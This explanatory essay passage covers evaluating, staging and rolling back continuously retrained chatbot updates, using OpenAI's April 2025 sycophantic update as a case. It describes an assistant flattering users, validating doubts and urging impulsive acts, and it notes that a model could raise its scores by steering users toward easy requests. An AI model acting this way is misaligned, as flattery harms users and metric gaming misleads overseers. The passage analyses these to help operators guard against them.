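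*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects the experience of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most agreed that the size of an effect often changes after the first few days of a test, but that a benefit rarely turns into a harm. In 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. The experts disagreed about how often novelty effects change a decision, though one platform discards the first few days of data to avoid them.

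The exceptions include changes to content quality. Facebook removed some quality controls from one group's feed, including those against clickbait. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less so. Sycophancy may be similar, because flattery can please people at first but make an assistant less useful later. Most of this evidence comes from feeds, search and video, so it is only a rough guide to chatbots.

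Discarding the first few days doesn't always help, because users change what they ask as they learn what a model can do. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives an example with two models that write emails. Both succeed on 90% of routine requests, but on difficult requests the old model succeeds 30% of the time and the new one 70%. The new model's first answers are so good that most of its users move on to difficult requests, while most users of the old model stay with routine ones. Averaged over two rounds, the success rate is 87% for the old model and 81% for the new one, even though the new model does at least as well on both kinds of request. Discarding the first round would make the comparison even more misleading.

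Conversely, a model can raise its average by steering people towards easier requests. A real improvement can also stay hidden because users learned not to ask the old model for difficult things. Li therefore recommends reporting results separately for each important kind of request.

A five-hour loop trains only on reactions to a version that users have just received. Consecutive versions may differ too little for users to notice, in which case novelty matters little. After a larger change, however, the loop could train on many rounds of first impressions before anyone had got used to the change.

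### Making an early update cheap to undo

In a staged release, the operator gives an update to a small share of users first and expands it if the results are good. Suppose undoing an update to a shared model's weights causes a loss of 100 units, 10 from restoring the old version and 90 from harm to users. With the other figures from the break-even example, releasing the update to everyone is worthwhile only if the probability of a lasting shift is above 55%.

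If only 5% of users get the update for the first week, the harm falls from 90 units to 4.5. An update made during a two-day shock then loses about 24 units instead of 108, while an update made for a 100-day shift still gains about 83 instead of 90. The threshold falls to 23%, assuming a week is long enough to tell a shock from a lasting shift.

If the operator only needs to know whether the change will last, waiting a week without releasing anything is better. That loses nothing in a shock and gains 83 units in a shift. A staged release also shows how people react to the new version, which the old version's data can't show, but the operator still has to measure the right things. OpenAI tested its April update on a small group first and went ahead partly because of that group's ratings.

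After the release, the operator can keep a random group of users on a frozen copy of the old version. *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement* (2026) points out that marketing, news coverage and seasonal demand can raise the use of a model just as an update comes out. Comparing use before and after the release would mix these effects with those of the update. These outside factors affect both groups of users, so the difference between the groups is a better measure of what the update did.

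The frozen copy also helps show when a shock has ended. Suppose the daily score for shorter answers rises to 4 and the operator trains the model to be brief. On the frozen copy, the score stays near 4 while users still want short answers and returns to 0 when they stop. The updated model's score would change too, but after ten updates in two days it would be hard to tell how much of the change came from users and how much from training. The operator should keep the comparison running after the feedback returns to normal, because the updated model will look better during a shock.

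Users of the two versions may start to send different requests, as in Li's example, so the operator should also give both models the same set of requests. Li uses a simple mathematical model to show that test results also become noisier when users and models adapt to each other. If half of any change in one answer carries over to the next through the user's reply, a long test needs about four times as many users for the same precision.

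In April 2025, OpenAI changed the system prompt on Sunday night and then took a day to restore the weights, which shows why it helps to have a faster, partial remedy alongside a rollback. If a model retrains every five hours, rolling it back two days discards about ten rounds of training. An operator with dated feedback records can recover the useful part by retraining from the saved version without the feedback that the shock affected.

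### What a rollback can't undo

Restoring a model's earlier weights doesn't undo what people have already done with its answers. OpenAI reported that the April update could validate users' doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse, and that many people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. Someone who sent an angry message on Saturday on ChatGPT's advice could not take it back after Monday's rollback. Similarly, faulty code from a bad version of a coding model stays in users' projects until somebody finds it.

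Notes in per-user memory can also survive a rollback. If a sycophantic model has recorded that a user's business plan is brilliant, the restored model will read that note in the next conversation. The operator would need to find the notes written while the bad version was running and check or delete them.

Users may also keep habits they learned from the bad version. People who saw it fail at difficult tasks may stop asking for help with them, so they have few chances to see that the restored model can do better. Telling users about the rollback can help.

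The feedback collected during those days stays in the training data unless someone removes it. Ratings that rewarded flattery could teach the next version to flatter, even though it starts from the restored weights. The operator should label each rating with the version that produced the answer, and exclude ratings of the bad version from later training until someone has reviewed them.
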